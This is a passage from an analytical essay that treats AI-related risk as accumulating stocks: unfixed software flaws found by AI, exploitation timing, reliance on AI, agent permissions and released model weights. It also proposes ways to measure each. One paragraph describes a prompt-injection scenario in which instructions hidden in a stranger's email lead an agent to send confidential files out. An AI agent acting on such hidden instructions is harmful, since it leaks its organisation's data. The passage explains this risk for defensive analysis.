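Other entries leave the ledger without a repair because they are marked as duplicates, meaning that somebody else has already reported the flaw. The flaw may still be in the software. The number marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

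Repairs are still slow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called it a major challenge that flaws are harder to fix than to find.

The ledger also covers only a small part of what AI has found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that organisations in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning had found 5,500 by October. The 129,000 is more than the whole world had entered in the CVE catalogue by mid-November, so many of them have no public record. Nobody counts newly written flaws either. Help Net Security notes that AI assistants produce throwaway programs whose flaws never reach any catalogue.

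A fix protects a machine only once its owner installs it, so the machines still open to attack form a further stock. Some machines will never get a fix. Copeland, which makes a controller for supermarket refrigerators, stopped issuing fixes for it in March 2026, Clubic reports. VulnCheck saw the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after it published 14 flaws in the device. The only ways to shrink this stock are to replace the controllers or keep attackers from reaching them over the internet.

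### How attackers use the backlog

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share Clubic describes as stable. If the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws has risen, because the number of published flaws has doubled. VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its 2026 list.

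Over a longer period, the share has fallen, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The fall could be an effect of record-keeping. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of published flaws without affecting the number that attackers use. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, keeps the two counts separate for this reason.

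Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Suppose the owner of a machine takes 30 days to install each fix, and each flaw that attackers will eventually exploit has the same chance of a first attack each day until it is attacked. Attackers would start exploiting 16% of those flaws before the owner fixed them at the old speed, and 23% at the new speed. The owner's backlog would be about 1.4 times as dangerous even though it had not grown.

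One measure of speed improved over the same period, as the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. An analyst would therefore have to keep re-estimating the danger per flaw. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because carbon dioxide, unlike attackers, doesn't adapt to people's defenses.

### Reliance and permissions

Reliance on AI is harder to define than a backlog of flaws. Two companies might use the same AI system to process every invoice. If it fails, one can go back to doing the work by hand the next morning, while the other can't because it has dismissed everyone who knew how. Their use of AI is identical, but the second relies on it far more.

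Mengesha and colleagues report that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public, and that outsiders rarely know how many decisions organisations have automated. An organisation could measure its own reliance on an AI system by switching it off during a drill and timing how long staff take to get work back to normal. If the time grows from one drill to the next, reliance is building up.

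Reliance may grow because a system works well. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors a month in a company's invoices, and staff check every invoice and catch 90% of the errors. One error a month gets through. A year later the system makes only five errors a month, and the staff, who now trust it, check one invoice in ten. They catch 9% of the errors, so between four and five a month get through. The system makes half as many errors, but the company pays more than four times as many wrong bills. The company has taken on more risk because the system improved, as banks do when they borrow more in a calm market.

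Permissions have a clearer unit, because an AI agent either can or cannot open a folder, send an email or make a payment. A company's computer systems normally record which of these an agent can do. Administrators can track the inflow and outflow because they know when they grant and revoke each permission. An auditor could check the records by having the agent attempt a harmless version of each action.

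But the danger from an agent's permissions depends on how they combine, so they cannot be added up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. An agent that can read confidential files but has no contact with outsiders cannot easily leak them. If it can also read emails from strangers and send replies, a stranger can hide instructions in an email telling it to send the files. Those two permissions, combined with access to the files, make a new kind of theft possible. An agent with 50 permissions, all to read public web pages, might pose much less danger.

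Permissions can also shrink much faster than reliance. An administrator can revoke every permission in minutes, but the company that dismissed its invoice staff may need months to train new people. A company that relies more on its agents would lose more by revoking their permissions, so it may leave a dangerous stock of permissions in place.

### When the size of a stock is a poor guide to risk

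Deepfake tools, software flaws and permissions have no common unit, so nobody can add them into one total. Even items in the same category differ widely. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of flaws fixed in an update is a misleading measure because attackers can exploit some flaws much more easily than others. Weighting flaws by severity would help only if people agreed on the weights. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

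AI companies can also remove some dangers much faster than any country could remove carbon dioxide from the air. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user in a day. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot replies about self-harm fell sharply in late 2025, after OpenAI changed its default model, even though the number of users was growing. A stock model based on user numbers would have predicted a rise.

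For the most dangerous capabilities, risk can jump without building up gradually. Suppose developers have released the weights of 1,000 models, none of which can help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Together they help no more with that step than one of them does. If model 1,001 can help, the risk rises on the day of its release. Each further copy then adds less risk, because the people most determined to misuse the model will already have one.

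The capability of the best released model rises only when a more capable model is released, and withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded does not lower it. The danger therefore outlasts the event that caused it, as the stock analogy implies, but nobody could predict it by counting releases.

### Why a quiet period is still weak evidence

Defenders of a stock view can accept all of these limits and still make a useful argument. If dangerous conditions are accumulating, a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the next will be safe, because the next year starts with a larger stock.

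Suppose a company's backlog of unfixed flaws starts at 100 in the first month and grows by 100 every month. Each flaw has a one-in-100,000 chance per month of leading to a serious breach. After two years, the company stops adding to the backlog but doesn't reduce it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws at the end of the year | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Added during the year | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
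| Flaws × months exposed | 7,800 | 22,200 | 28,800 |
| Chance of a serious breach | 7.5% | 20% | 25% |

The company would most likely have no breach in the first year. If it had none and did not know the true rate, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of three breaches per 7,800 flaw-months. At that rate, it should expect between eight and nine breaches in the second year. If the backlog had stayed constant, the upper limit for the second year would have been about three.

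Growing use can make a quiet year misleading in the same way, even without a stock of flaws, because an agent that does three times as many tasks has three times as many chances to fail. The stock view adds something in the third year, when the company creates no new flaws but its chance of a breach is the highest yet. A regulator who watched only the number of new flaws would think the problem was over.

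Recent data show that the exploitation of flaws can rise quickly after a calm period. In July 2026, Business Standard reported that the US government's list of exploited flaws had not grown faster than usual, despite the record number of discoveries. An executive at the security company Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, about 80 a month. Its total of 1,363 by mid-November implies more than 190 a month since the end of June.

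VulnCheck's list is broader than the government's, so its rise does not prove that the July assessment was wrong at the time. Catalogues also date a flaw from when they list it, so some of the rise could come from older attacks that have only now become known. There is little sign that attackers are working through the flaws AI has found. By 9 November they had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. Many of those flaws are recent, so attackers may not have got to them yet.

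### Measurements that would decide the question

The most direct test is whether harm follows the size of a stock or the flow into it. Some evidence already exists for software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers first exploited roughly 200 of the 495 flaws from early 2026 within 31 days of publication. About 60% had therefore been public for more than a month when first exploited, which suggests that old, unrepaired weaknesses matter at least as much as new announcements.

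Holidays provide a natural experiment. According to Help Net Security, the number of published flaws often dips then because the people who process them are away. Exploitation should fall within a few weeks of such a dip if attackers depend mainly on new announcements, but hardly change if they draw on the backlog. Researchers would need to avoid dips that coincide with the attackers' own holidays.

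Security researchers could measure the backlog by regularly scanning a random sample of internet-connected machines and recording how many run software with known flaws. This method would count a fix only when somebody had installed it, and it would not depend on any company's ledger.

Hidden flaws are harder to count, but their number can be estimated with a method biologists use for animals they cannot see. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another team, working separately, finds 80, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a fifth of all flaws, there are about 400 (100 × 80 / 20). The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, and two teams using the same AI model would overlap even more. Repeating the estimate each year with the same methods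 could still show whether AI search is reducing the stock of hidden flaws or programmers are adding new ones just as fast.

Companies could publish how many AI agents have permission to make payments or delete records without a person's approval, and how many harmful actions were blocked and how many were completed. If harm rose as more agents had these permissions, even when the number of tasks stayed the same, permissions would be worth tracking separately from tasks.

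Investigators could record which program produced each deepfake and when that program came out. This would replace the assumed half-life of 24 months with a measured one. If programs more than two years old still accounted for half of new cases, stopping new releases would do little to reduce harm for years. If nearly all cases involved programs from the past six months, harm could fall soon after releases stopped, even if thousands of old copies remained on people's computers.
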